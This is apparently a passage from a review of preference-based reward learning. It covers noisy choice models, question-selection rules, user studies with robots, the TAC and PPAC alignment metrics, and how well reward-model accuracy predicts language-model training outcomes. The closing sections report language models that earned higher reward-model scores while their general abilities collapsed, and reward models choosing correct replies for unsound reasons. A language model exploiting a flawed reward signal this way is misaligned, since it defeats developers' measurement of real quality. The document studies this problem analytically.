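Adding "About Equal" as a third answer reduced the number of wrong answers by between 51% and 64%. The formulas almost guarantee a fall of this size. For any single question with a δ of 1, they reduce the probability of a wrong answer by between 46% and 63%, because some users who would have guessed now answer "About Equal". The fall is therefore a consequence of the model, not a finding about users. Each "About Equal" answer is still useful, because it raises the belief in weights under which the two options have similar rewards.

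The counts of "About Equal" answers are also higher than the formulas seem to allow. In driving under information gain, for example, with 25 questions and 1.7 wrong answers, the model implies an average of at most about 7 "About Equal" answers, but the count is 9.0. Perhaps the simulations did not count every choice of the slightly worse option as wrong. The forced-choice counts are better evidence because they do not have this problem.

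### One model in several roles

In both papers, the noisy choice model generates the answers and also determines how easy the questions were, so counting wrong answers can't independently check how easy they were. With enough simulated users, the share of correct answers must match the model's average probability of a correct answer, even if the model describes people poorly.

Under information gain, the model's third role is to help select the questions by estimating how uncertain the person will be. The simulated users answer these questions accurately because they follow the same model. If something else confused real passengers, such as two long clips that differ for only a second, the simulation would not reveal it.

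The evidence for maximum regret is a little more independent, because Wilde and colleagues had its learner assume that users answer every question with 85% accuracy. Each answer therefore multiplied the odds of a weight vector that predicted it, relative to one that didn't, by .85/.15, or about 5.7. The odds should change by a factor of about 16 at an ease of .94, but by only 1.2 at an ease of .55. The learner was too cautious about clear questions and too confident about near-ties, but it performed well.

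Information gain used the true choice model, yet its questions were harder than those from maximum regret in both driving tasks. This is reasonable evidence that maximum regret finds larger differences in reward. The simulation assumes that larger differences make questions easier, so it can't show whether this is true for people.

A stronger test would generate the answers from a different model than the one used for selection. Flanigan and Si did this for weight error and regret, but not for ease. Ratings from real users provide another check.

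### The scale of the rewards

Ease also depends on the scale of the rewards, which has nothing to do with how clear the question is. If a question has an ease of .84, doubling all the rewards raises it to .97, and halving them lowers it to .70.

Fixing the length of the weight vector does not solve this, because the features also have scales. Bıyık and colleagues scaled each feature to have a variance of 1 under random actions. In the four-feature driving task of Wilde and colleagues, each feature is an average over the path. Extended driving adds totals, such as the summed sideways movement, and navigation uses path lengths and travel time. Totals and lengths can be much larger than averages, so the ease of .99 in navigation may come from the units. We therefore can't conclude from these figures that people find navigation questions easier than driving questions.

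Comparing rules within one task is safer, but even then their ranking can depend on the scale of the rewards. Suppose one rule selects two questions with a D of 2 each, and another selects one with a D of .2 and one with a D of 8. The average ease is .88 for the first rule and .77 for the second. If all rewards are a tenth as large, the averages are .55 and .60, and the second rule looks better.

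The rationality coefficient β can correct the scale if researchers fit it to real answers. Bıyık and colleagues describe how a system could learn β along with the weights. Without such a fit, an ease of .94 is a prediction about a user whose consistency the researcher has assumed.

### Visible differences and useful answers

A passenger may not see a large difference in reward. For example, they may care a great deal about the gap to a cyclist but not notice, in a short animation seen from above, that one drive leaves 20 centimetres less. The model would still predict a confident answer if the learned features record the difference. Conversely, a motorway and a coast road look completely different, but a passenger who likes both equally cannot choose between them. The model treats this question like one about two identical drives, because D is 0 in both cases.

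The model also doesn't account for how many features the person has to weigh up. With weights of 1 on time and closeness, D is 3 for a drive that saves 3 minutes at the same closeness, and also for a drive that saves 10 minutes but has a closeness score 7 points higher. The model predicts 95% accuracy for both questions, although only the second requires a trade-off.

Easy questions can also be useless. For the earlier drives A, B and C, suppose again that s, the weight on closeness, is equally likely to be .3, .5 or .8. The table gives the ease of each comparison, averaged over the three values.

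| Comparison | Average ease | Is the best drive then known, if answers are error-free? |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | .71 | Only if the answer is A |
| A or C | .69 | No |
| B or C | .62 | Always |

The hardest comparison is the most useful. All three passengers prefer C to A, so that question is fairly easy to answer, but the answer doesn't help tell the passengers apart.

The 2020 results also show that easier questions don't always lead to better learning. Maximum regret's questions were easier than information gain's by the widest margin in the four-feature driving task, but the final behaviour there was no better. In navigation, the two rules' questions were equally easy, so maximum regret's lower path error must have come from the content of its questions.

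## Studies of people answering the questions

In simulations, a question is hard to answer only when the noisy choice model makes it hard. Several research groups have therefore put such questions to people and asked how easy they were to answer. Most of these studies had 12 to 25 participants. They measured ease mainly through ratings, which do not measure accuracy, since a passenger can choose between two drives quickly and confidently and still pick the one they would enjoy less.

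### Information gain against volume removal

In simulation, volume removal led to more wrong answers than information gain. In the same 2019 paper, Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules on people. Fifteen people worked with the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 worked with a real Fetch robot, which has wheels and one arm. In each task, participants answered 15 questions from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced each one. They had to choose one of the two trajectories and could not answer "About Equal".

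After each question, participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that it was easy to choose. They found the information gain questions easier in all three tasks, with p below .005. This agrees with the simulated counts of wrong answers. The paper gives the ratings only in a chart, so it is hard to tell how much easier the questions were. It also used a two-sample test, which ignores that the same people rated questions from both rules.

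After each question, participants also said whether they could tell the two options apart. Volume removal produced several pairs that they could not distinguish, and information gain avoided this. The difference was significant in driving and tossing but not on the Fetch robot. With only 12 people, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two conditions only if the difference is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, so the Fetch result is weak evidence that the problem was absent there.

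Bıyık and colleagues compared the learned weights by showing each participant in the driving and tossing tasks two final trajectories, one planned with the weights from each rule. Participants significantly preferred the information gain trajectory in both tasks. The researchers skipped this step in the Fetch study because planning the trajectories would have taken too much computation.

This evidence is valuable because participants judged the behaviour by their own preferences. But they rated a single statement, that trajectory A suited them better than trajectory B, and A was the information gain trajectory. People tend to agree with statements, and the paper doesn't mention swapping the labels. Participants had also ranked the features beforehand to encourage consistent answers, so a passenger who has never thought about the features may answer less consistently.

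Wrong answers could not be counted in this study because the participants' true weights were unknown. The ratings and final trajectories suggest that easier questions led to better learning, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from fewer mistakes.

### Options of nearly equal value

Market researchers face the same problem in conjoint analysis, which infers how much buyers value each attribute of a product from their choices between hypothetical products. A question has utility balance when the respondent values the options almost equally. Balanced questions are attractive because nobody can predict the answers, which is also why volume removal favours near-ties, but they raise response error.

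The noisy choice model already predicts some of this error, so a designer who uses the model has allowed for it. Questions with closely matched options do further harm if they make people less consistent than the model predicts, perhaps because people get tired or stop trying.

The rationality coefficient β would then be lower for hard questions than for easy ones. When the options are nearly tied, the information in an answer is proportional to β², so halving β quadruples the number of answers the system needs to learn the same amount. A system that assumes a constant β would overestimate how much it learns from hard questions and ask too many of them.

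The pairs that participants in the 2019 study could not tell apart are an extreme case, since participants can only have guessed at the answers. Bıyık and colleagues did not estimate β separately for easy and hard questions, so the study doesn't show how quickly people become less consistent as the options get closer.

### Planned and random trajectories

People can also find two options hard to compare because they can't tell what the robot is doing. Tung and colleagues tested CRED, their method for designing the scenes used in the questions, on 25 people from a university campus. Each person tried three methods on two tasks, carrying coffee over a table and delivering food along streets, with six questions per task. The trajectories appeared as arrows drawn over the scene.

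The two baselines were also used in the simulations. One planned with the average of the belief, and the other chose from random trajectories in random environments. The table gives median results. Participants rated ease on the same statement as in the 2019 study and reported workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about demands such as mental effort, time pressure and frustration.

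| Measure | CRED | Random trajectories and environments | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease (1 to 7, higher is easier) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Correlation with true reward, table | .97 | .75 | .51 |
| Correlation with true reward, delivery | .78 | .57 | .38 |

CRED was significantly better than both baselines on every measure, except that its correlation in the table task was higher than that of random trajectories but not significantly so. That task had a few outliers, perhaps from participants who did not follow the instructions.

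The random trajectories had been competitive in the delivery simulations, but people found them harder to interpret. Their ease ratings also varied widely, with an interquartile range of 3.75 points on a scale of 1 to 7. The noisy choice model cannot predict this difficulty because it depends only on the difference in reward. Simulations can therefore favour methods whose questions confuse people.

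The correlations should be read with more caution, because Tung and colleagues told participants which preferences to use. In the delivery task, they said that the robot should avoid asphalt and that grass might waste energy, then measured accuracy against weights of −5 for asphalt, −2 for grass and −1 for path length. The instructions didn't say how long a detour to accept to avoid grass, so two people could both follow them carefully, answer differently and receive different scores. This affects all three methods, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the correlations.

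Assigned preferences also change what an ease rating means. A participant following the instruction about asphalt mostly has to see which route crosses it, while someone answering for themselves must also decide how much they care about asphalt.

### Telling people what to look at

Merker and colleagues studied whether it helps to tell people which feature a question is about. Their 12 participants answered questions about a robot arm carrying coffee. All received the same four objectives: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from both the laptop and the person.

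The robot began with a belief learned from simulated demonstrations that had neglected either the laptop or the person. Each participant went through four conditions, with 10 questions for each of the two neglected features, or 80 questions in total. The conditions combined two choices:

- **Starting belief.** The system used either the standard belief or the informed prior, which discards the misleading evidence about the neglected feature.
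- **Explanation.** Participants saw either no explanation or a message that the robot was unsure about the neglected feature and that they should focus on it.

| Starting belief | Explanation | Mean workload (0 to 100) | Mean rank by participants (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Informed | No | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Standard | Yes | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Informed | Yes | 17.2 | 2.08 |

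Explanations significantly lowered workload. They also made the questions easier, as rated on two 7-point items, and made the purpose of the questions clearer. The informed prior had no significant effect on any of these ratings. Explanations and the informed prior each improved the learned behaviour by about the same amount, and using both worked best. A better choice of questions can therefore improve learning without making the questions feel easier.

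The benefit of explanations is surprising because in the simulations, adding an explanation to the standard system eventually led to worse results than leaving it out. The simulated users attended to every feature unless told otherwise, so an explanation could only remove information from their answers. Real people have limited attention and may neglect some features even without an explanation. Another possible reason is that the objectives came without weights. Participants without an explanation had to invent their own trade-offs, which may have differed from those that Merker and colleagues used to score the results.

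Explanations also simplify the task when a study assigns participants their preferences. A participant who knows that the robot should avoid the laptop, and that the question is about the laptop, only has to see which trajectory stays further from it. Researchers learn little from that answer about how far out of its way the person would want the robot to go.

Some participants noticed this limitation. One found it easier to teach the robot when they knew what it was unsure about. But another was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and a third liked deciding for themselves how to balance the features. On average, participants ranked explanations higher, but the differences were not significant.

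The effects on learning were extremely large for a study of this size. The difference between having both aids and having neither was 5.8 times its standard deviation across participants. Participants could plausibly be this consistent because they all had the same objectives and the robot always started a given task from the same demonstrations. People with different preferences would probably vary much more.

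Merker and colleagues also compared the workload in the explanation conditions with data from 12 other people who had taught the robot by moving its arm. Physical demand was 3.8 out of 100 for answering comparison questions and 31.7 for moving the arm. The averages without physical demand were 20.1 and 22.7, which did not differ significantly. Answering questions took less physical effort, but the study doesn't show that it took less mental effort than moving the arm.

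### Answering with a slider

A choice between two drives reveals which one the passenger prefers, but not by how much. In the scale feedback method of Wilde and colleagues, the user moves a slider towards the better option, and further if the preference is stronger. The slider runs from −1 to 1. For a user who makes no errors, its position is

ψ = (R(P) − R(Q)) / (αδ),

where P and Q are the two options and δ is the largest difference in reward between any two trajectories. The parameter α sets how large a share of δ it takes for the user to push the slider all the way to one end. If the formula gives a value beyond −1 or 1, the slider stays at the end.

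An error-free slider position between the two ends gives an equation that the weights must satisfy, which narrows them down much more than a choice does. People don't place the slider exactly, so the model adds normally distributed noise to ψ and rounds the result to the nearest tenth.

Wilde and colleagues estimated the standard deviation of this noise at .35, based on a pilot study with three people. If a person's preference corresponds to a slider position of .2, noise this large pushes the slider past the middle to the wrong side about 28% of the time. At .5, this happens about 8% of the time. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that such a high estimate may mean their model of the answers is inaccurate.

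They then ran two online studies in which people taught a Fetch robot to serve a drink. Participants used their own preferences about the drink, the speed and the robot's path around a pan. They answered 10 questions with each method and rated from 1 to 5 how well the best trajectory under the learned weights suited them. They also gave slider answers to 10 further random questions, which were used to test the predictions. In the choice conditions, participants could also answer "About Equal".

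| Study | Answer | Selection of questions | Log-likelihood of held-back answers | Rating of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 people | Slider | Information gain | −29.7 | 4.2 |
| 18 people | Slider | Random | −36.2 | 3.6 |
| 18 people | Choice | Random | −51.2 | 3.9 |
| 14 people | Slider | Information gain | −28.8 | 4.5 |
| 14 people | Choice | Information gain | −46.0 | 4.2 |

The slider led to significantly better predictions in both studies. It still did better when Wilde and colleagues repeated the first study's analysis with a test set of three slider answers and three choices per person. They ran this check because the original test answers also came from a slider, which might have given it an advantage.

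If the paper uses natural logarithms and a probability for each of the slider's 21 positions, guessing every position with equal probability would give a log-likelihood of 10 × ln(1/21) = −30.4. The best method was only slightly better than this, and the methods with lower scores were worse than guessing because they made confident predictions that were wrong.

Participants were nevertheless fairly happy with the behaviour, and their ratings did not differ significantly between slider and choice questions. Wilde and colleagues suggest that 10 questions were enough to find a good trajectory for this task, even if the system could not yet accurately compare two inferior ones. Participants gave higher ratings when questions were chosen by information gain than when they were chosen at random, 4.2 against 3.6, but the difference was borderline significant.

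People found the slider harder to use, rating its ease at 3.8 out of 5 in the first study and 3.6 in the second, compared with 4.5 and 4.6 for choices. They also did not find it significantly more expressive. Yet their slider answers were more informative, which is a reason not to choose a method by ease alone. Whether the extra information is worth the effort depends on whether the system needs accurate predictions or only one good trajectory.

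### Letting people build the comparison

In all these methods, the robot chooses the question. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, the person builds an ordered pair of trajectories instead. A person who knows the goal can build one that corrects the robot's largest mistake, but only if they know what the robot has already learned.

The 101 participants took turns with a simulated partner, so the robot's belief changed between their turns. In some conditions, the robot showed them a pair of trajectories to bring them up to date. It chose this pair either to summarise its average belief or to correct the participant's likely errors about that belief.

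The correcting pairs led to a higher final alignment than either summaries or no information. The paper also measured how much regret the participants removed in their own turns, and on that measure correcting pairs were better than no information but not better than summaries. The choice between weight error and regret can therefore change the conclusion of a study with people, as it does in simulations. However, these participants were teaching a reward they had been given, so the result doesn't show how easily people answer a robot's questions.

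### Summed reward or departure from optimal play

The noisy choice model assumes that people compare the total reward of two trajectories. This assumption may be wrong when people see only a short segment of a longer task. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) proposes that people also consider whether the robot is acting well given what comes next.

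Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination and each step has a reward of −1. In one segment the van takes two steps towards the destination, and in another it takes two steps away. Both segments have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people choose between them at random. But the van ends up three steps from the destination in the first segment and seven in the second.

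Knox and colleagues call the difference from optimal play the regret of a segment:

regret(segment) = V(start) − (summed reward + V(end)),

where V is the best total reward still available from a given position. The first segment has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If people follow the noisy choice model with regret in place of cost, they pick the first segment 98% of the time.

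In maximum regret selection, regret instead means the loss from planning with one set of weights when another is true. The two regrets are equal when the segment is a complete trajectory that the robot planned with the wrong weights, and both are differences in reward.

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online and taught them a delivery game. The reward was in dollars, with a large gain for reaching the destination and a large loss for hitting a sheep. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who misunderstood the game or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

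Each model's score is its average loss on held-back answers, measured as negative log-likelihood. Guessing gives .69, summed reward gave .62 and regret gave .57. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the answers people gave. Regret is the better model, but it still leaves a lot unexplained. Some of the loss is unavoidable because people could answer "same", and neither model can score below .69 on such an answer.

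A more direct test held the difference in summed reward constant, and people still tended to prefer the segment in each pair that improved the van's position more. This is good evidence that people consider more than the reward collected in the segment.

The choice of model also affected what the system learned. When Knox and colleagues split the data into 20 to 100 small training sets, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the summed-reward model. With at least 181 preferences per set, both models always did. The researchers had collected some of the preferences specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without them, that model did worse than acting at random.

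The regret model is based on the assumption that people can recognise optimal play. It did well even though Knox and colleagues deliberately made this difficult in most positions of the game. But the participants had studied the rewards and practised the game, and the researchers removed those who misunderstood it, so the remaining answers are more reliable than those of an ordinary group.

For the driving questions, the two models differ mainly in how they treat the end of a clip. Both drives start from the same position, so V(start) cancels out. If one clip ends on an open road and the other ends behind a slow lorry, a passenger may prefer the first even if the drives are otherwise equal. A system that assumes summed reward would attribute this answer to some feature within the clips, or treat it as a mistake. Showing complete trips avoids the problem, because no reward follows the end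 of a trip.

### Maximum regret questions remain untested on people

None of these studies asked people questions chosen by maximum regret. In the 2020 paper that introduced this rule, Wilde and colleagues measured ease only with simulated users and left a user study for future work. Their 2021 paper adapted the rule to sliders but also tested it only in simulation. Its human participants answered questions chosen by information gain or at random.

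Researchers usually compare new methods with information gain instead. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) reports two in-person studies with a Fetch robot. The studies compared information gain with a rule that also favours questions revealing what the robot has learned. The second study examined how the questions affected people's views of what the robot had learned and whether it was ready for use. A test of maximum regret could examine the same effects, since questions chosen by maximum regret show two behaviours that the robot might adopt.

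The CRED study provides some indirect support for maximum regret. Like maximum regret, CRED shows people two trajectories that are each best under some plausible weights, and people found these comparisons easy. But CRED selects the pair by information gain and changes the scene, so the high ratings may have other causes.

People may also find these questions difficult, because the best trajectories for two very different passengers often differ in several features at once. The noisy choice model does not account for the effort of weighing these features against each other. In the study by Merker and colleagues, people found it easier to focus on one feature.

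In the 2021 simulations with little noise, choosing questions by maximum regret led to better behaviour than choosing them at random, but to worse predictions of held-back answers. Wilde and colleagues explain that maximum regret provides little information about comparisons between mediocre trajectories, which are common among random test questions. In a study with human participants, held-back answers alone could therefore count against maximum regret even if people preferred the resulting behaviour. Participants would also need to compare the final trajectories, with the labels in random order.

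Such a study could repeat some questions to estimate response error without assigning people preferences. If people answer a question correctly with probability q each time, and their errors are independent, they give the same answer twice with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 82% would imply that q is .9. People who remember their first answer will appear more consistent than they are, so the repeats should come much later or use mirrored scenes. The study would need about 34 people, each answering questions from both rules, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in ease.

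## Measuring error when the true preferences are unknown

Researchers have no true weight vector to consult for a passenger in a real car, so they cannot compute the alignment metric, the weight error or the regret. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), this is normal because people mostly learn a reward when nobody knows the true one.

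### Substitutes for the true weights

The easiest substitutes are the predictive measures (choice accuracy and log-likelihood on held-out answers), but the passenger's mistakes limit the score. If the passenger follows their own preferences in 85% of answers, even the true weights would predict only about 85% of them correctly. A function that disagrees with those preferences on one question in ten would score about 78%. Researchers rarely know the limit, and a short session has too few answers to distinguish the two scores. For example, a function that predicts 16 of 20 answers correctly has an accuracy of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 58% to 92%.

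Held-back answers also cannot reveal a mistake that the passenger makes every time. If the screen makes gaps between cars look larger than they are, the same misjudgement affects the answers used for learning and those used for testing, so the function scores well by reproducing it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* makes the more general point that when human approval is used for both training and testing, failures in the two tend to coincide.

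Asking the passenger to compare final behaviours is closer to what matters, but the answer also depends on how the system turned the reward into behaviour. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, add that training a policy for every candidate reward takes a lot of computation, and that designers who judge rewards this way may tune them to one algorithm or one environment. The comparison is also relative. A passenger may prefer drive P to drive Q even if both are poor, and measuring the regret of P would require comparing it with the passenger's best possible drive, which nobody knows how to plan.

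Researchers can instead give participants a set of preferences to act out, as in the studies of the delivery robot and the coffee-carrying arm. The researchers then know the right answer to any question that their instructions settle. Instructions with exact weights would settle every question, but participants would then be doing arithmetic instead of judging what they like. Such studies can test whether a system learns a preference that someone is trying to convey, but they are poor evidence of how consistently people answer for themselves.

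### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani and colleagues propose a measure for designers who have a person's rankings but no true reward. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) measures how far a reward function and a person agree on the order of a set of trajectories:

1. Collect trajectories that differ clearly in behaviour.
2. Ask the person to rank them, or to compare as many pairs as is practical.
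3. Compute each trajectory's total reward under the candidate function, and use the totals to order the same pairs.
4. Count the pairs on which the two orders agree (P) and disagree (Q), the pairs that tie only under the reward (X₀), and the pairs that tie only for the person (Y₀).
5. Compute TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

The formula is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of rank agreement. It gives 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.

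Drives A, B and C from the earlier example last 10, 12 and 10.5 minutes and have closeness scores of 4, 1 and 2. A passenger ranks C first, B second and A last. The table shows how four candidate weight vectors score against that ranking.

| Weights (time, closeness) | Costs of A, B, C | Agree | Disagree | Tied under the reward | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 14, 13, 12.5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
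| (3, 2) | 38, 38, 35.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | .82 |
| (2, 1) | 24, 25, 23 | 2 | 1 | 0 | .33 |
| (1, 2) | 18, 14, 14.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | .33 |

Without ties, TAC is twice the choice accuracy, minus 1. Like accuracy, it gives the last two rows the same score, although only (2, 1) leads the car to the passenger's favourite drive.

TAC can test more of a reward function if the person ranks gambles as well as certain outcomes. In an example from the 2025 paper, a safe drive has a reward of 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −50. These rewards put the three outcomes in the right order, so TAC is 1. A gamble with a 90% chance of the safe drive and a 10% chance of the crash has an expected reward of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. With the gamble included, the two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, and TAC falls to .67. The gamble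 shows that the crash penalty is too small, which can't be learned from the order of the three outcomes alone. The penalty would have to exceed 90 for staying parked to rank higher than the gamble.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that rescaling the rewards by a positive factor does not change TAC, and that potential shaping does not change it either if the trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states. In a small test game, coefficients based on 12 trajectories correlated highly with those based on 1,200, which suggests that a short ranking can be enough if the trajectories are varied.

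### Tuning rewards with its help

The same paper reports a study in which 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning chose between ready-made reward functions for that game. They picked the function that trained better agents in 65% of choices when they saw only the functions, and in 93% when they also saw each function's TAC. The "expert" ranking used to compute TAC came from the game's own score, so the preferences in this test were known.

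In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave eleven practitioners the harder task of tuning the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of trajectories on video. Participants saw 15 of these pairs. Each time they changed the weights, all participants saw the new total reward of both trajectories in each pair, and six also saw the TAC. The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final weights.

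Agents landed on the pad in 63% of trials with weights from the TAC group and in 20% with weights from the other group. The second figure has a standard error of 20 percentage points. With only five people in that group, one person's weights must have worked almost every time and the other four people's almost never. The difference was significant (p = .042), but the test appears to be one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about .08. The result is encouraging, but one more success in the smaller group could have overturned it.

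Participants with TAC also reported about 30% less workload. Participants without it could have counted the agreeing pairs themselves, so the benefit came from having one number to improve. Tuning was still laborious, averaging 44 adjustments with TAC and 50 without.

### Agreement as a training objective

If people can tune weights to raise TAC, a computer should be able to do it faster. The obstacle is that TAC changes in steps. A small change in the weights usually reorders no pair, so it gives a learning algorithm no hint of which way to go. Muslimani and colleagues therefore use a smooth version, Soft-TAC, which is the average over all comparisons of

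y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)).

Here G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the two trajectories, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply. As α grows, Soft-TAC approaches TAC.

The usual training objective is cross-entropy, the negative log-likelihood under the noisy choice model. It corrects bad mispredictions much more strongly than Soft-TAC does. If the learned function favours the wrong trajectory by 3 and α is 1, the gradient with respect to that difference has magnitude .95 under cross-entropy and .01 under Soft-TAC. Training with Soft-TAC therefore barely adjusts the function to fit answers that strongly contradict it. This helps if those answers are mistakes, but it could be harmful early in training, when the function itself is more likely to be wrong.

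| Task | Result | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Task's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher (robot arm) | Final return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | Final return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7 (racing) | Lap time in seconds | 270.7 | 277.7 | 276.0 |

The difference was significant only in racing, where the comparisons came from recorded lap times rather than people's preferences. The system learned a single weight there, for progress along the track. Soft-TAC raised it to 7.0, but under cross-entropy it stopped at 0.5 because a minority of mispredicted comparisons counteracted the rest. In the other three tasks, both objectives led to much worse behaviour than the task's own reward, so fitting people's comparisons was not enough to recover what that reward measures.

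### When every pair agrees

A reward function can order every test pair correctly and still be seriously wrong. Wang, Ou and colleagues criticise TAC on these grounds in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (AAAI 2026). They built five reward functions of decreasing quality for each of two tasks. In one, an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. In the other, a simulated animal must run fast. Two of the functions add a bonus for an irrelevant second goal. The table also shows scores from their own measure, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC).

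| Reward function | TAC, key and door | PPAC, key and door | TAC, running | PPAC, running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | .98 | 1.00 | .99 |
| True reward with shaping | 1.00 | .98 | 1.00 | .99 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | 1.00 | .64 | 1.00 | .75 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 1.00 | .48 | 1.00 | .52 |
| Constant or random reward | −1.00 | −.94 | −1.00 | −.93 |

TAC separates only the useless function from the rest. PPAC produces finer distinctions by generating behaviours of intermediate quality:

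1. Use the preferred trajectories to estimate how good each action would be if an expert took over afterwards.
2. Train a first policy to imitate the rejected trajectories.
3. Improve this policy in small steps towards the expert's behaviour, and keep several of the policies along the way.
4. Run each policy, compute its total reward under the candidate function, and rank the policies by it.
5. Compute the Spearman correlation between this ranking and the order in which step 3 produced the policies, averaged over starting states.

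Wang and colleagues prove that every exact step improves the policy under the true reward, even though that reward is unknown. The order of the policies can therefore substitute for a person's ranking.

The criticism is fair to TAC as they used it, but the problem is mainly the pairs they chose. Every pair compared a fully trained agent with a half-trained one, so any reward function that captures this large difference gets a perfect score. If there are five policies and the reward function swaps the best two, PPAC's Spearman correlation falls to .9, and TAC computed on all ten pairs of the same policies falls to .8. A test restricted to the best and worst policies would still give 1. PPAC adds the intermediate policies, but a person could supply similar information by ranking a more varied set of trajectories.

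PPAC also makes the strong assumption that all the preferred trajectories come from a policy that is optimal under the true reward. This assumption fails when a passenger picks the better of two mediocre drives. If there are few trajectories, the estimate in step 1 can be poor, and the order is then no longer guaranteed. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a high score supports the reward function only in situations that the trajectories cover.

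### Reward models for language models

The problem is most acute for the reward models used to train language models. Their parameters have no true values to compare with, so developers rely mainly on accuracy. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, lists benchmarks that measure it. The original RewardBench counts how often a reward model scores the better of two replies higher. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), mostly tests whether the model scores the one good reply among four highest, so guessing gives 25% accuracy.

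Whether accuracy predicts good behaviour depends partly on how developers use the reward model. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N replies and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm such as PPO trains the language model itself to write replies with higher scores.

Several groups have tested how well accuracy predicts the outcome. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, reversing a different share of the answers for each, and treated each model in turn as the true reward. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 replies and 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, and judged the results by standard tests such as mathematics problems. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, compared a handful of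 reward models, including one they built to be perfectly accurate but give likely replies very similar scores. In the largest recent test of reinforcement learning, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 13 reward models each.

| Study | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | .75 | .61 |
| Malik and colleagues | .87 (Pearson) | Rough signal among weak reward models only |
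| Razin and colleagues | Not tested | .20 on the language model's own replies, −.54 on others |
| Shang and colleagues | Not tested | Below .4, sometimes negative |

All figures are Spearman correlations except where marked. In three of the studies, the "true" reward was itself a reward model, so their figures measure agreement between models, not human satisfaction. Shang and colleagues found similar trends when they used a GPT model to judge the replies instead.

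The negative figure from Razin and colleagues partly reflects a reward model they built specially, and with so few reward models, a single one can change the sign. The gap between .61 and "below .4" is more informative. The ten reward models in the 2024 study started from the same language model they were later used to train, and differed only in how many wrong answers they had learned from. Shang and colleagues used public reward models chosen for their diversity. Malik and colleagues found that results dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model had different origins, even if the reward model had a top benchmark score. When the origins and training prompts matched, reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark worked about equally well. So accuracy can rule out bad reward models but is a weak guide to choosing among decent ones.

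In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that write out a justification before choosing a reply. On three benchmarks, their accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. Yet a language model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the same language model trained with RRM-32B earned higher rewards but collapsed on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions.

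Lai and colleagues attribute this to reward models choosing the right answer for the wrong reason. In their example, someone writes that a presentation went terribly, and the reward model picks the more sympathetic reply, which is the better one, but picks it because it has bullet points. They used another AI model to check the reward models' justifications and found unsound reasons behind 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices on one benchmark, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. The explanation is plausible, but two models are too few to establish it. The better reward model also came from the same family as the language model it trained, which may have helped.

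Accuracy can also be measured against the wrong person's preferences. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of good-quality replies that differ in whether they meet one user's stated needs. No reward model they tested exceeded 76% accuracy on these pairs. They report that scores on the pairs predict the quality of personalised replies significantly better than scores on earlier benchmarks, for both best-of-N sampling and PPO.

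### How optimisation leaves the test data behind

Best-of-N sampling picks from replies that the language model would have written anyway. Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, since only the ranking matters. Reinforcement learning instead makes high-scoring replies more common, including kinds that were rare or absent in the data used to measure accuracy.

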